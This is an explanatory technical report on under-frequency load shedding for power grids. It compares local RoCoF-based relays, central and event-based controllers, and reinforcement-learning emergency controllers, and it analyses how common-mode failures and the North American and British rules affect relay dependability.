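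Sun and colleagues devised a way to remove the swings using only local measurements. The local frequency curve bends downward when it is above the average and upward when it is below, so it crosses the average roughly where the bending reverses. The slope of a straight line from the start of the event to the first reversal gives the average RoCoF. Of 3,045 simulated estimates from 29 substations, 88% were within 5% of the true value.

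In four cases reported in detail, the RoCoF was accurate to within 2%, but the calculated deficit was 17 to 22% too small. For a 1,200 MW loss, the relays calculated 936 MW. The researchers attribute the gap to the inertial response of the generators and to the dip in voltage just after the loss. The frequency still recovered in those cases because the governors on the remaining generators made up some of the difference.

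The adaptive scheme outperformed a fixed plan in simulation. With 75% renewable generation and a 1,800 MW loss, the frequency fell to 49.20 Hz, compared with 48.89 Hz under the fixed plan. In another case, with a 1,400 MW loss, the relays were set to cover only 60% of the estimated deficit. They shed a fifth less load than under the fixed plan, and the frequency fell no lower.

However, the method takes time. The relays ignore the first 500 milliseconds after a loss, and the first reversal usually came at around 600 milliseconds. With a 30% deficit and an inertia constant (H) of 2 s, the frequency would be at 47.75 Hz by then if nothing else had responded, below every load-shedding stage that European law requires.

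Jones and colleagues time the fall in frequency instead of calculating the deficit. Their relay starts a set of timers when the frequency falls past 59.8 Hz and checks them when it reaches 59.3 Hz. If that half-hertz drop took more than half a second, the fall is slower than 1 Hz per second, and relays controlling 5% of the load trip without further delay. Faster drops trip 13%, 18% or 23% of the load. If the drop took less than a twenty-fourth of a second, the relay does not trip, because only a motor running down or a brief disturbance could make the frequency fall that fast. Two lower stages at 59.0 and 58.7 Hz remain, and some relays reconnect their load if the frequency overshoots.

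Their own results show why the lower stages have to remain. Losing 780 MW on the grid without wind power and losing 190 MW on the grid with 67% wind both made the frequency fall at about 1.25 Hz per second. No relay can distinguish these two events by RoCoF, but one needs four times as much shedding as the other. The scheme cut 710 MW in the first case because the frequency kept falling until the lower stages operated. In the second case, it automatically reconnected some customers, leaving 190 MW disconnected.

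Over all 52 cases, the frequency ended more than half a hertz from normal only twice with the new scheme, against 26 times with the fixed plan. The total load shed across the cases fell only slightly, by 200 MW from 22,400 MW, so the new scheme mainly distributes the same shedding better among large and small losses.

The comparison favors the new scheme in two ways. It could shed up to 860 MW, while the fixed plan could shed only 600 MW, which accounts for some of the improvement after the largest losses. The engineers also adjusted the settings on the same model grids they used for the final test. When they simulated short circuits to check for false trips, the calculations broke down on the grids with more than 50% wind, so they could not trust the results. Two of the four authors work for Siemens, which makes the simulation software, and Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), which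 makes relays. The scheme has a patent pending.

The engineers also played back 11 of the simulated cases to a real relay, which selected the right amount of load to shed in ten. In the eleventh, a voltage jolt from the generators disconnecting started the timers early, so the relay measured a slower fall in frequency than the true one. When the engineers repeated the simulation with that error, the scheme shed the same amount of load and the frequency settled at the same level.

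### A central controller

A central controller can deal with the errors in H by tracking which machines are running. Manson and colleagues, who work for SEL, describe a system of this kind for industrial sites. Relays at every generator and every load that the site can disconnect send signals to one controller when the frequency or RoCoF passes a set level. The controller then goes through the following steps:

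1. It sorts the relays into islands by the time of their signals. Two separate islands will almost never pass the same threshold in the same millisecond.
2. It adds up the inertia of the generators and large motors in each island.
3. It calculates the deficit from the RoCoF and that inertia, and subtracts what the remaining generators can still add.
4. It picks loads from a priority list, using their current consumption, until they cover the rest.
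5. It sends trip commands to the relays at those loads.

In the refinery example, the controller would find that the inertia had halved and shed 25 MW. The inertia figure is still approximate because the sum includes only the largest machines. The relays also have to be the same model and generation, since different models track a falling frequency differently.

Engineers at SEL, a vendor, say that it takes less than 20 milliseconds on most systems to get from detection to the closing of the trip contact. That excludes the time the breaker needs to open. They also say that, in their experience, simple frequency relays have about a 50% chance of rescuing an industrial power system. They give no data for that figure, and industrial sites have much less inertia than a national grid.

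On a large grid, the signals have farther to travel. Sun and colleagues compared their local relays with an ideal central controller in 10,000 simulations of a 1,000 MW loss. They assumed average delays, including the breaker, of 300 milliseconds for the central scheme and 150 milliseconds for the local one. The frequency fell 0.1 Hz lower with the central scheme. Both schemes stopped the fall, so the extra delay mattered little in that case, though this result depends on the assumed delays. Sun and colleagues also note that a controller receiving measurements from every generator doesn't need RoCoF, because those measurements show which generators have failed and how much power they were supplying.

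### Triggering on the event

A controller that receives a signal when, for example, a generator's breaker opens can act before the frequency has fallen. Engineers call this event-based triggering, whereas response-based schemes wait for the grid's frequency or voltage to change.

A central controller can work out which loads to disconnect before a fault occurs. *The Application of a Redundant Load-Shedding System for Islanded Power Plants* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2008) describes such a scheme for two Saudi Aramco petrochemical plants that share a power network with no connection to a public grid. The network has seven gas turbines, and the scheme can disconnect 12 large motors of about 15 MW each. About once a second, the controller receives the output of each turbine and the consumption of each motor. It works out which motors to disconnect for each of ten possible events (the loss of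 any turbine, of the line between the plants or of either of two connections inside the plants), so when one occurs it only has to look up the answer.

The plants are 12 kilometers apart. The engineers, one of them from SEL, measured each step of the sequence with the signal crossing that distance twice. The last row of the table adds the six cycles that the General Electric handbook allows for a breaker on a 60 Hz grid.

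| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the lost turbine crosses to the other plant | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| A relay there passes the report to the controller | 4 ms | 15 ms |
| Controller selects the motors and replies | 12 ms | 27 ms |
| Trip command crosses back | 10 ms | 37 ms |
| Relay closes its trip contact | 4 ms | 41 ms |
| Breaker opens | 100 ms | 141 ms |

Over a direct serial link instead of an Ethernet network, the same sequence took 13 milliseconds up to the trip contact. Both routes met Saudi Aramco's limit of 60 milliseconds. The breaker takes most of the total time, and a local relay has to wait for it too.

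In the earlier example of a 50 Hz grid with a 30% deficit and H = 2 s, the frequency falls at 3.75 Hz per second. It reaches 49.47 Hz after 141 milliseconds, and the fall stops there if the controller has disconnected the right 30% of load. The fixed plan in the previous section stopped the same fall at 48.15 Hz and cut 48% of load. With the 300-millisecond delay that Sun and colleagues assume for a large grid, the event-based scheme would stop it at about 48.87 Hz, still well above the fixed plan's lowest frequency.

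The advantage is largest on small grids with little inertia. At a fertilizer plant that Manson and colleagues describe, the frequency could fall at 7.5 Hz per second if the plant lost its connection to the public grid. It would take 0.13 seconds to drop from 59 Hz, where the first frequency-based stage operates, to 58 Hz, where the generators disconnect. A local relay and breaker of the kind in the General Electric handbook would take longer to shed load.

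Event-based schemes cannot respond to an event that is not on their list. They also miss some shortages that develop without a breaker opening, such as when a turbine loses its fuel supply. Broken wiring or a dead battery can also stop the signal. For these reasons, SEL's engineers call a frequency-based backup mandatory. At the Saudi plants, ordinary under-frequency relays disconnect motors at four levels from 59.0 down to 58.0 Hz if the central scheme has not acted. If the central system fails, the plants therefore still have the same protection as a fixed scheme.

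### What is in service

Central controllers are in use at industrial sites, where one company owns the generators, the loads and the cables between them. Hydro-Québec's event-based shedding is the clearest example operating on a public grid, and local relays back it up. Most of the rest of North America still relies on fixed plans.

Jones and colleagues report that some of those plans include local corrections for shedding the wrong amount. In the western grid, relays cut a further 6% of load in three steps if the frequency stalls at 59.3 or 59.5 Hz for 15 to 60 seconds. Others reconnect up to 5.1% of load if the frequency overshoots and rises above 60.5 Hz. These relays need neither H nor a communication link. They are slow compared with a collapse, except for the last reconnection step, which acts a quarter of a second after the frequency reaches 60.9 Hz.

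The schemes that calculate a deficit have mostly stayed in simulation. Li and colleagues attribute this to the need for communication links that are almost always available and to biased estimates of RoCoF and inertia. Xcel's engineers considered monitoring RoCoF centrally but rejected it because it would have required costly links to remote substations, and a storm could have cut those links when the grid needed them.

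They had not deployed their local RoCoF scheme by 2025 either, although they make a strong case for it on cost. About half of Xcel's 200 UFLS relays in the region are programmable. By one set of estimates, reprogramming those would cost about $200,000 and replacing the others about $15 million, compared with $690 million for batteries that achieve a similar result and $1.1 billion for spinning machines that restore the lost inertia. The batteries would keep more customers connected, since they supply power instead of cutting demand. Before Xcel could use the new relay settings, the regional planner would have to endorse them, and the region might have to change its reliability standard.

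## The case for learned emergency controllers

An adaptive relay that calculates the deficit from RoCoF can shed twice the right amount of load if it uses the wrong value for the grid's inertia. A learned controller skips that calculation and chooses its actions with a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic with thousands of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs the network through simulated emergencies and adjusts the numbers to favor actions that led to better outcomes.

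Supporters of learned control criticize fixed plans for where they cut load as well as how much. Justin and Paternain (2024), in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a plan with preset blocks may disconnect customers far from the fault, which can overload lines. A trained neural network can use measurements from across the grid to choose where and how much load to shed, and it responds quickly because the heavy computation is done during training.

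In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) object that engineers base emergency settings on a few typical scenarios and then leave them in a "set-and-forget" mode. Real collapses are rare, but a simulator can generate as many as a learned controller needs for training. Kilembe and Papadopoulos (2025) write in *Deep reinforcement learning adaptive under-frequency load shedding for frequency control* that fixed plans assume predictable load and generation, an assumption that weakens as more plants connect through power electronics.

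### How training produces a controller

These controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. The designers choose the inputs, the possible actions, how the score is calculated and the simulated emergencies used in training.

A learned controller's inputs are usually voltages, frequencies or power flows at chosen substations, along with the share of load still connected. A single reading cannot show whether a voltage is recovering or falling, so Huang and colleagues give their controller the ten most recent readings.

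The controller sends a command to each substation it can reach, typically to shed a fixed portion of the load there or leave it connected. The network that Huang and colleagues trained has one output for every combination of commands. Three substations give 8 combinations, but thirty would give more than a billion, so this design only works for a small number of substations. For larger grids, Mukherjee, Huang and colleagues train a separate network for each area and another to coordinate them (*Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

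The score, or reward, subtracts points for disconnected load and for any frequency or voltage outside set limits. Training favors behavior that scores well, so the relative size of these penalties largely determines how the controller behaves.

The simulator starts from a given grid state, applies a fault such as a short circuit, and solves the equations for the generators, lines and loads a few milliseconds at a time. In the version by Huang and colleagues, the network receives new measurements every tenth of a second and returns a command, which the simulator carries out and scores. Early in training, most commands are random so that the program tries actions it would otherwise miss. After a set number of steps, training stops and the network's weights stay fixed. In an emergency, the controller only has to collect the measurements, run them through the network and send the trip commands.

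### A worked case on a 68-bus grid

Justin and Paternain used the IEEE 68-bus system, a standard test model with 16 generators and 86 lines. A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect, such as a substation. Their controller can shed load at the seven buses with the most demand. At each of up to four steps, it picks some of the seven and cuts 5% of the load at each, so no bus loses more than 20%.

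The controller receives the power flowing in and out at the generators and loads, but not the frequency. After each step, a separate check predicts whether the frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz if any short circuit on a list occurred. If the check fails, the controller sheds more load. The controller therefore works out how much load must be off for the grid to withstand the listed faults, which is closer to the Saudi plants' precalculated response than to an under-frequency relay.

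The reward combines the two aims:

reward = −(load shed) + λ × c

Here c is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, and the weight λ is the number of points a pass adds to the score. Suppose one more step of shedding incurs a penalty of 0.1 points and raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points. At λ = 1 the expected gain from the check is 0.05 points, so the controller scores better by leaving the customers connected. At λ = 10 the expected gain is 0.5 points, so it scores better by shedding.

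To create the training cases, Justin and Paternain randomly varied generation between 70 and 120% of its normal level and load between 90 and 150%. Of the 9,950 resulting conditions, 3,410 failed the check, and the controller trained on those. Training took 125 hours because every listed fault was simulated after every step, so they trained a second neural network to predict the result of the check, which cut the time to about 49 minutes.

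The second network's predictions were right 94% of the time, but about 8% of the conditions it labeled safe were unsafe. Justin and Paternain therefore also tested the finished controllers with full simulations. The table gives those results for 100 unsafe conditions, averaged over five training runs.

| Weight on safety (λ) | Conditions made safe | Load shed, compared with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.5% | 1.0 |
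| 1 | 76.8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 89.6% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 92.2% | 2.0 |

Raising the weight from 10 to 20 made less than 3% more of the conditions safe but increased load shedding by about 9%. As in the Vermont researchers' optimization, the right weight depends on the operator's priorities.

The remaining 8% of conditions would not necessarily end in a blackout. A failure at the low end means the frequency would drop into the range where ordinary relays operate. Some of these conditions may also have needed more than the 20% the controller could shed at each bus.

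The abstract claims better performance than conventional under-frequency load shedding (UFLS), but the reported results only compare learned controllers with one another, using different weights and different versions of the check. A well-tuned fixed plan might have shed less load. The test conditions came from the same random ranges as the training conditions, with the same kind of fault, so the 92% measures performance on emergencies similar to those in training.

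When Justin and Paternain removed the measurements from a quarter of the buses, the share of conditions that passed the check in the table hardly changed, staying at about 88%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 85% to 99%, which suggests that this version of the check became too lenient when it had less information.

### PNNL's work on voltage

The longest line of research on learned load shedding comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory where Huang and most of his colleagues worked. Their controller sheds load to correct low voltage instead of low frequency. After a short circuit, the motors in home air conditioners can stall and hold the voltage down for several seconds. The standard they used requires the voltage to recover to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. Under-voltage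 relays respond by shedding load in steps at each substation.

Huang and colleagues used a modified 39-bus test grid. The controller receives eight voltages and the share of load remaining at three buses, and every tenth of a second it can shed 20% of the original load at each of those three buses. The reward drops by 1,000 points if any voltage is still below 95% four seconds after the fault ends. Before that, it penalizes voltage shortfalls, load shed and commands to shed load that is already gone, with weights of 260, 150 and 3. The researchers set these weights partly by trial and error. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Yue and Wang later built the recovery standard into the inputs and the reward, and they say their method needs no weight tuning.

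Training took 21 hours on one workstation and used short circuits at three buses, lasting up to 0.08 seconds. The tests covered 960 cases with faults at 30 buses, lasting up to 0.1 seconds, at four load levels from 80 to 120% of normal. In half of them, the researchers also made a 10% change to the settings that govern when the motors stall, to imitate errors in the simulator. The grid and the kind of fault were the same as in training, but most of the locations and all of the load levels were new to the controller, which makes this a harder test than the one on the 68-bus grid.

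Load shedding was necessary in 462 of the cases, and the learned controller scored higher than under-voltage relays in 92% of those. The researchers also compared it with model predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to calculate the best response during the emergency. The learned controller outperformed it in 57% of cases when the grid model was accurate and in 91% when the model's motor settings were wrong.

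In one case at 120% load, the relays had not restored the voltage three seconds after the fault. They shed 120 MW, 60% of the load at one bus, where the learned controller shed none and still met the standard.

The comparison with the relays has two weaknesses. Huang and colleagues do not describe how they chose the relay settings, so it is unclear whether the relays were well tuned. They also scored every method by the reward used to train the learned controller, which favors that controller, although the example above shows that the gain can be physical as well.

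A learned controller's gain over under-voltage relays also does not carry over directly to under-frequency load shedding (UFLS). Voltage differs from one substation to the next, so an under-voltage relay cannot detect whether its neighbors have already shed enough load, and several may trip where one would have been sufficient. A controller that receives measurements from all the substations can avoid this unnecessary shedding. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, so UFLS relays already have much of this information, and a learned controller has less to improve.

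### How fast a trained controller can act

A trained network can plausibly decide within milliseconds. The network in PNNL's load-shedding controller has two inner layers of 256 units, so one decision takes fewer than 100,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in well under a millisecond. Huang and colleagues report an average computation time of 0.13 seconds. If that covers the whole eight-second simulation, with a decision every tenth of a second, each decision took less than 2 milliseconds. Model predictive control took almost 24 seconds, which is too long for emergencies in which relays operate.

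The network's speed is therefore an advantage over methods that solve an optimization problem during the event, but not much of one over a relay, because measuring the grid and opening the breaker take most of the time in both cases. A controller that acts every tenth of a second can also add a delay of up to 0.1 s, during which the frequency drops almost 0.4 Hz in the earlier example with a 30% deficit and H = 2 s.

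### Training with safety limits

A penalty in the reward discourages a bad outcome without ruling it out. Suppose a controller loses 1,000 points for a violation that happens in one emergency out of 10,000. The average loss is 0.1 points per emergency, so training could favor a controller that allows the violation but saves slightly more load in every other case. Last-resort defenses operate only in rare disturbances, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) states that standard reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average reward, gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially in such disturbances.

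PNNL's researchers responded by putting limits into the training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained a load-shedding controller under a safety constraint. They report better voltage recovery on the 39-bus grid and an ability to adapt to faults that were not in the training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) discusses two ways to impose the limit, either as a constraint in the optimization or through a barrier function. A barrier function is a term that typically grows without bound as the voltage approaches the limit, so that shedding less load could never make up for reaching it. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) develops the barrier approach and notes that earlier work had paid relatively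 little attention to safety.

These methods shape what the controller does in the simulated cases, but guaranteeing its behavior for every possible input would need a formal proof about its neural network. The 2026 work on shielding instead adds a safety layer that runs alongside the learned controller. That work addresses routine operation, such as switching lines and adjusting power stations, not last-resort load shedding.

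Safety means something different in much of the research on routine operation. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learned grid controllers, counts any failure to meet demand as a violation and sets the permitted total at zero. Training a controller to that standard discourages it from shedding load. This is sensible on an ordinary day, but a last-resort controller has to shed load when nothing else will save the grid. A good result on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a controller is fit for the last-resort role.

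### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three recent designs address frequency directly, and all three come from simulations on versions of the 39-bus grid.

Lai, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control*, trained a controller that adjusts generator output and sheds load in stages. It kept the frequency above 59.58 Hz and brought it back to 59.91 Hz within 40 seconds. It also worked for fault locations absent from its training and for loads between 90 and 110% of normal, a narrower range than in PNNL's 2019 tests. It shed much less load than an earlier learned controller, the only baseline named in the abstract.

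Their controller also tolerated communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds, which is reassuring about the links but suggests that the simulated emergencies were mild. If the frequency stayed above 59.58 Hz with that delay, it was falling at about half a hertz per second or less while the controller waited. At the 6 Hz per second seen in South Australia, it would have dropped almost 5 Hz in the same time. A typical North American fixed plan would not have started to shed load at 59.58 Hz, so these tests cover frequencies above the range where last-resort shedding operates.

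Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Adaptive Load Shedding Using Dual DDQN toward Criterion-Aware Post-Fault Frequency Recovery*, come closest to replacing the relay itself. They train two networks together in a central simulation, one to choose how much load to shed and the other to choose how long to wait first. The trained pair then runs at the load substations, where it responds to how far and for how long the local frequency deviates from the grid code's recovery standard. This design needs no central controller during the emergency, but because decisions at many sites depend on the same training, the substations could make the same mistake. The researchers call the method effective and adaptable, but the abstract gives no figures and no comparison with existing relays.

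Kilembe and Papadopoulos add a learned controller to an ordinary UFLS scheme, which stays in operation as the last resort. They report that the combination can reduce the load shed while keeping the frequency stable, with very little computation. They kept the UFLS scheme because methods trained on data can be unreliable in situations they weren't trained on and have sometimes made extreme events worse.

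None of the three abstracts reports a comparison with a fixed plan that engineers had optimized for the same grid. That would be the most informative test, since the Vermont researchers gained a good deal from better settings alone. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the published savings comes from learning and how much from replacing poor settings.

### How close they are to use

PNNL has taken learned emergency control furthest toward a real utility. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved up to a 300-bus test grid. They trained a network with a few extra inputs that engineers can adjust for new conditions without retraining it. The network outperformed other learned controllers and model predictive control, but the summary of the results does not mention a comparison with a fixed scheme.

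A larger project ran from 2019 to 2022 with Google, the software company V&R Energy and PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. PNNL's final report, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control* (2023), describes tests on a 2,000-bus model of Texas and a 20,000-bus model of a real transmission system. For the second model, PacifiCorp supplied 30 planning models and 1,008 snapshots from its control system. The researchers analyzed 1,459 states of the western grid to select a representative sample for training. On the Texas model, they tested a combination of learned and rule-based control on 110 cases, including 20 extreme faults. The project plan had called for extreme faults that were not used to train the learned controller.

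On PacifiCorp's models and data, the system responded about 20% faster than what the report calls "today's industrial application" and improved the amount of generation that tripped by 70%. The public report does not describe how that application was set up, so we can't tell from these figures whether the system would beat a well-tuned fixed scheme. PNNL (2019) earlier claimed that its first algorithm reduced the number of customers affected by 20 to 65% and the recovery time by 16% on average, but those figures came from a test environment.

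PNNL (2021) describes the system as a decision-support tool for control-room operators, who otherwise respond to alarms by hand. According to the final report, it should cut the time for emergency action "from minutes to seconds". That would be a large gain for slow voltage problems, but a response time of seconds is too slow to do the job of UFLS relays.

The researchers connected their software to V&R Energy's commercial tools and tested it on data from the utility's control system, but the final report describes no trial in which the software operated breakers on a live grid. They released the code publicly, and the report lists no follow-on funding.

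No public grid is known to rely on a learned controller for last-resort load shedding. According to the 2026 work on shielding, reinforcement learning still has limited use on real power systems, even for routine operation, where mistakes are easier to correct.

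## Whether many relays fail independently

Engineers accept that local relays shed somewhat too much or too little load, partly because they don't expect the relays to fail together. If the battery in one substation is flat, one district keeps its power when it should have lost it, but the relays elsewhere still work. A common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many supposedly separate devices at once, would remove that protection.

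### What the British rule takes for granted

Britain's Grid Code, the technical rules for companies connected to the British grid, sets a minimum dependability for load-shedding relays. The Grid Code Review Panel's *Proposed Amendment of Appendix 5 of the Connection Conditions* (2006) states that a failure to trip at any one shedding point "would not harm the overall operation of the scheme", although many failures would leave less load to disconnect. It sets the minimum at 96%, which means that the average shedding point should fail less than 4% of the time. According to the proposal, relay failures will therefore not reduce the load under control by more than 4%.

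An average failure rate of 4% doesn't show how many relays will fail in a given emergency. If relays fail independently, about 4% of them will fail each time, with slightly more failing in about half of all emergencies. But the average is also 4% if every relay works in 24 emergencies and none works in the 25th.

The Grid Code Review Panel addressed some causes of failure that relays could share. Each relay must take its voltage supply from the network at its own substation, never from a standby generator or another part of the owner's system. The British network companies were also replacing old, slow relays with modern ones from several approved manufacturers, which made it less likely that one design fault would affect them all.

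The same text permits another kind of shared failure, because it lets owners set the voltage below which a relay blocks itself anywhere from 55 to 90% of normal. In a collapse like Italy's in 2003, low voltage could make every relay over a wide area block itself even though none is faulty.

### Working the numbers

Suppose a plan uses 1,000 relays that control equal amounts of load, and each fails to trip 4% of the time, independently of the others. On average they shed 96% of the planned load. With p for the chance of failure and N for the number of relays, the typical distance from that average is

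standard deviation = √(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points. The relays would shed less than 94% of the plan in only about one emergency in a thousand. A smaller number of relays does little harm. With 200, about as many as Xcel has in its region, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. Unequal blocks matter more. If ten of the 1,000 relays control half the load between them, the figure rises to 3.1 points, as if the plan had only 40 relays.

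Suppose a central controller made the decisions instead of the relays, and that it failed 1% of the time and otherwise tripped every breaker. It would shed 99% of the planned load on average, three percentage points more than the relays, but in one emergency out of a hundred it would shed nothing.

If there is also a 1% chance that a defect stops all 1,000 relays, such as an error in the software they share, their average falls to 0.99 × 96%, or about 95%. Like the central controller, they then shed nothing in one emergency out of a hundred. This makes them worse than the central controller on average and no better in the worst case.

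| Scheme | Average share of plan shed | Standard deviation | Emergencies with nothing shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent relays | 96% | 0.6 points | practically none |
| Central controller that fails 1% of the time | 99% | 9.9 points | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 relays with a 1% chance of a shared defect | 95% | 9.6 points | 1 in 100 |
| Central controller with 1,000 independent relays as backup | 99.96% | 0.4 points | practically none |

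The table overstates how well the central controller performs, because the controller still depends on a breaker and wiring at each substation. If the 4% of failures come from those parts rather than the relays, the central scheme also sheds about 95% on average.

Comparing the averages is also a mistake, because a shedding plan contains spare load. The plan in the earlier time calculation could cut 48% of load, and a 30% deficit needs only 62.5% of that. Independent relays would fall short only if more than 375 of the 1,000 failed, which is not realistic when each has a 4% chance of failing. Shedding 99% of the plan instead of 96% gains almost nothing in an emergency, but if the central controller fails, no load is shed and the grid blacks out.

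Spare load also helps against shared failures, as long as they are partial. Suppose one manufacturer made a third of the relays, spread evenly over the stages, and a defect disables all of them. In the first section's example, with a 10% deficit and stages of 5%, two stages stopped the fall at about 48.76 Hz. With the defect, each stage cuts only 3.3%, so a third stage operates, the fall stops at about 48.58 Hz, and customers hardly notice the difference. With the 30% deficit and the 48% plan, the working relays can still shed 32% of load, which is barely enough. If the manufacturer had made half the relays, they could shed only 24%, and the frequency of a grid with H = 2 s would keep falling by 0.75 Hz per second after the last stage. Buying from several manufacturers therefore protects a large scheme better than adding relays of the same make.

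Reliability engineers often measure shared causes of failure with one number, β, the fraction of a device's failures that also disable its counterparts. If β is 10% and each relay fails in 4% of emergencies, all the relays fail together in 0.4%, or one in 250. Engineers can't calculate β from the average failure rate, and the rules that govern the relays produce little evidence about it.

### How North American rules treat scattered relays

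In North America, utilities can check distributed UFLS, meaning schemes made up of scattered relays, on a lighter schedule than most other grid protection because failures are expected to stay small. NERC's *Protection System, Automatic Reclosing, and Sudden Pressure Relaying Maintenance* sets this separate schedule. The table gives the longest permitted interval between checks for equipment that doesn't monitor itself. A trip coil is the electromagnet that releases a breaker.

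| Equipment | Most other protection | Distributed UFLS |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | 6 years | 6 years |
| Voltage measurement | 12 years | 12 years |
| Voltage of the substation's battery supply | 4 months | 12 years |
| Trip coil of the breaker | 6 years | no periodic check for distribution breakers |

The difference is reasonable if a dead relay does nothing worse than leave one feeder connected. A feeder's breaker also has to open for ordinary short circuits, so there is a fair chance that one of these will reveal a bad trip coil. No such routine event tests the under-frequency function. NERC's technical reference on relay maintenance repeats an old description of relays as "silent sentinels", because they generally do not show how well they work until something goes wrong on the grid.

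Longer intervals leave more hidden failures. If devices break at a steady rate and only a test finds the broken ones, the chance that a given device is dead at any moment is roughly

failure rate × test interval / 2

A 4% chance with tests every six years corresponds to a failure rate of 1.3% a year. At that rate, a device tested every 12 years would be dead about 8% of the time. By the calculation in the previous part, this is tolerable if the failures are independent, since 92% of a generous plan is still enough.

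Owners can also set their own maintenance intervals from experience. They group at least 60 components of the same design and may choose any interval at which no more than 4% of the components they check have a problem that counts. Such problems include failed parts and conditions found during maintenance that need correction, but not cases in which protection operated wrongly because of design errors, software errors, wrong settings or mistakes in configuring or applying it. Identical relays share most of these excluded causes. A group could meet the 4% limit even if every relay in it had the same software fault, provided the maintenance tests did not trigger the fault. If a test did trigger it, all the relays in the sample would fail.

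Reports of wrong operations don't provide the missing evidence either. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* covers under-frequency shedding only where it is meant to trip parts of the bulk transmission system, so it appears to exclude the usual relay, which trips a distribution feeder. Utilities have had to review relay settings and tripping times after a real under-frequency event, but such events are rare.

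Central schemes must meet a stricter test. NERC's category of remedial action schemes covers those that detect predetermined conditions and respond automatically, for instance by tripping generators or load. The definition quoted by FERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator, excludes UFLS "comprised of only distributed relays", so a scheme in which one controller decides which substations shed load does not get that exclusion.

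NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires planners to check a scheme's dependability and security at least every five years. For dependability, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event the scheme was designed for, even if a single component fails when the scheme should act. For security, the grid must stay stable if a single faulty component sets the scheme off by mistake, with no cascading failures and with voltages and equipment loadings within limits.

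Designers can pass the dependability test by duplicating equipment, by providing an automatic backup, or by arming more load than they need, so that the scheme still sheds enough if one block fails to trip. Arming extra load applies the idea behind distributed UFLS to a central scheme. For security, designers can add voting, such as requiring two of three devices to agree before the scheme acts.

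NERC exempts schemes from the single-component tests if neither a failure nor a false operation could contribute to cascading or instability. One of its examples is a centrally controlled scheme that sheds load at low voltage to protect a contained area. Whether central control is a problem therefore depends on how much of the grid one failure can affect.

Planners must meet performance requirements for the failures they are expected to plan for, but not for what the planning standard calls extreme events. A remedial scheme built only for extreme events therefore has no performance requirement to meet and needs no duplicate equipment, though it must still pass the test for false operation. A central last-resort scheme could comply even if the failure of a single part could stop it from working in a collapse.

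A single-component test also doesn't account for shared software. Suppose an operator installs two identical controllers, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 emergencies. If 10% of the failures come from a shared cause, both fail about once in 900. The controllers pass the test because each can take over when a part in the other breaks, but a programming error would stop both.

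### Devices that acted together

Common-mode failure has occurred in simple local equipment. In the best-documented cases, though, the devices that acted together were protecting generators, and most of them operated as they were set to.

In the European split of 4 November 2006, the generators that disconnected at low frequency more than doubled the western grid's deficit, from 4.7% of load to 10.4%. Each generator had its own protection and no communication link joined them, but they disconnected in the same few seconds because the frequency was low for all of them. ENTSO-E's model assumes that wind plants in some countries disconnect at 49.5 Hz, which is 0.5 Hz above the first stage of under-frequency load shedding (UFLS), though wind was not the only generation lost in 2006.

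The shared signal that lets UFLS relays coordinate without messages also makes separate devices with the same setting act together. Engineers avoid this in a shedding plan by spreading the relays over several thresholds, but nobody had coordinated the generators' settings in the same way.

Germany's solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels to alternating current, posed a larger risk. Rules from the 2000s required them to disconnect immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This was a sensible way to help a grid with too much power when only a few rooftops had panels. By the early 2010s, the rule applied to many gigawatts of solar capacity, well above Continental Europe's primary reserve. On a sunny day, a modest rise in frequency could have disconnected more generation than the reserves could replace, and the frequency would then have plunged.

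A 2012 German ordinance started a program to change the settings of several hundred thousand installations. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, and the program gave many older ones different thresholds so they would not all disconnect at once. UFLS stages use different thresholds for the same reason. When ENTSO-E's engineers compared shedding plans in 2014, they assumed that the German program and a similar one in Italy were complete. They still rated a plan as fully acceptable only if the frequency stayed below 50.2 Hz after shedding.

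Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019 involved both generator protection and UFLS relays. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and within seconds the Hornsea offshore wind farm and part of the Little Barford gas power station stopped supplying power. The lightning also set off protection on small generators across the country. These devices detect signs that a generator has been cut off from the main grid, such as a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage or a high RoCoF. By the operator's estimate, they disconnected about 500 MW of generation that had not been cut off and could have kept running. This was a security failure in many simple, local, deterministic devices at once.

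Little Barford then lost more output, bringing the total loss to nearly 1.9 GW, against reserves of about 1 GW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and the first stage of UFLS operated, cutting off about 1.1 million customers.

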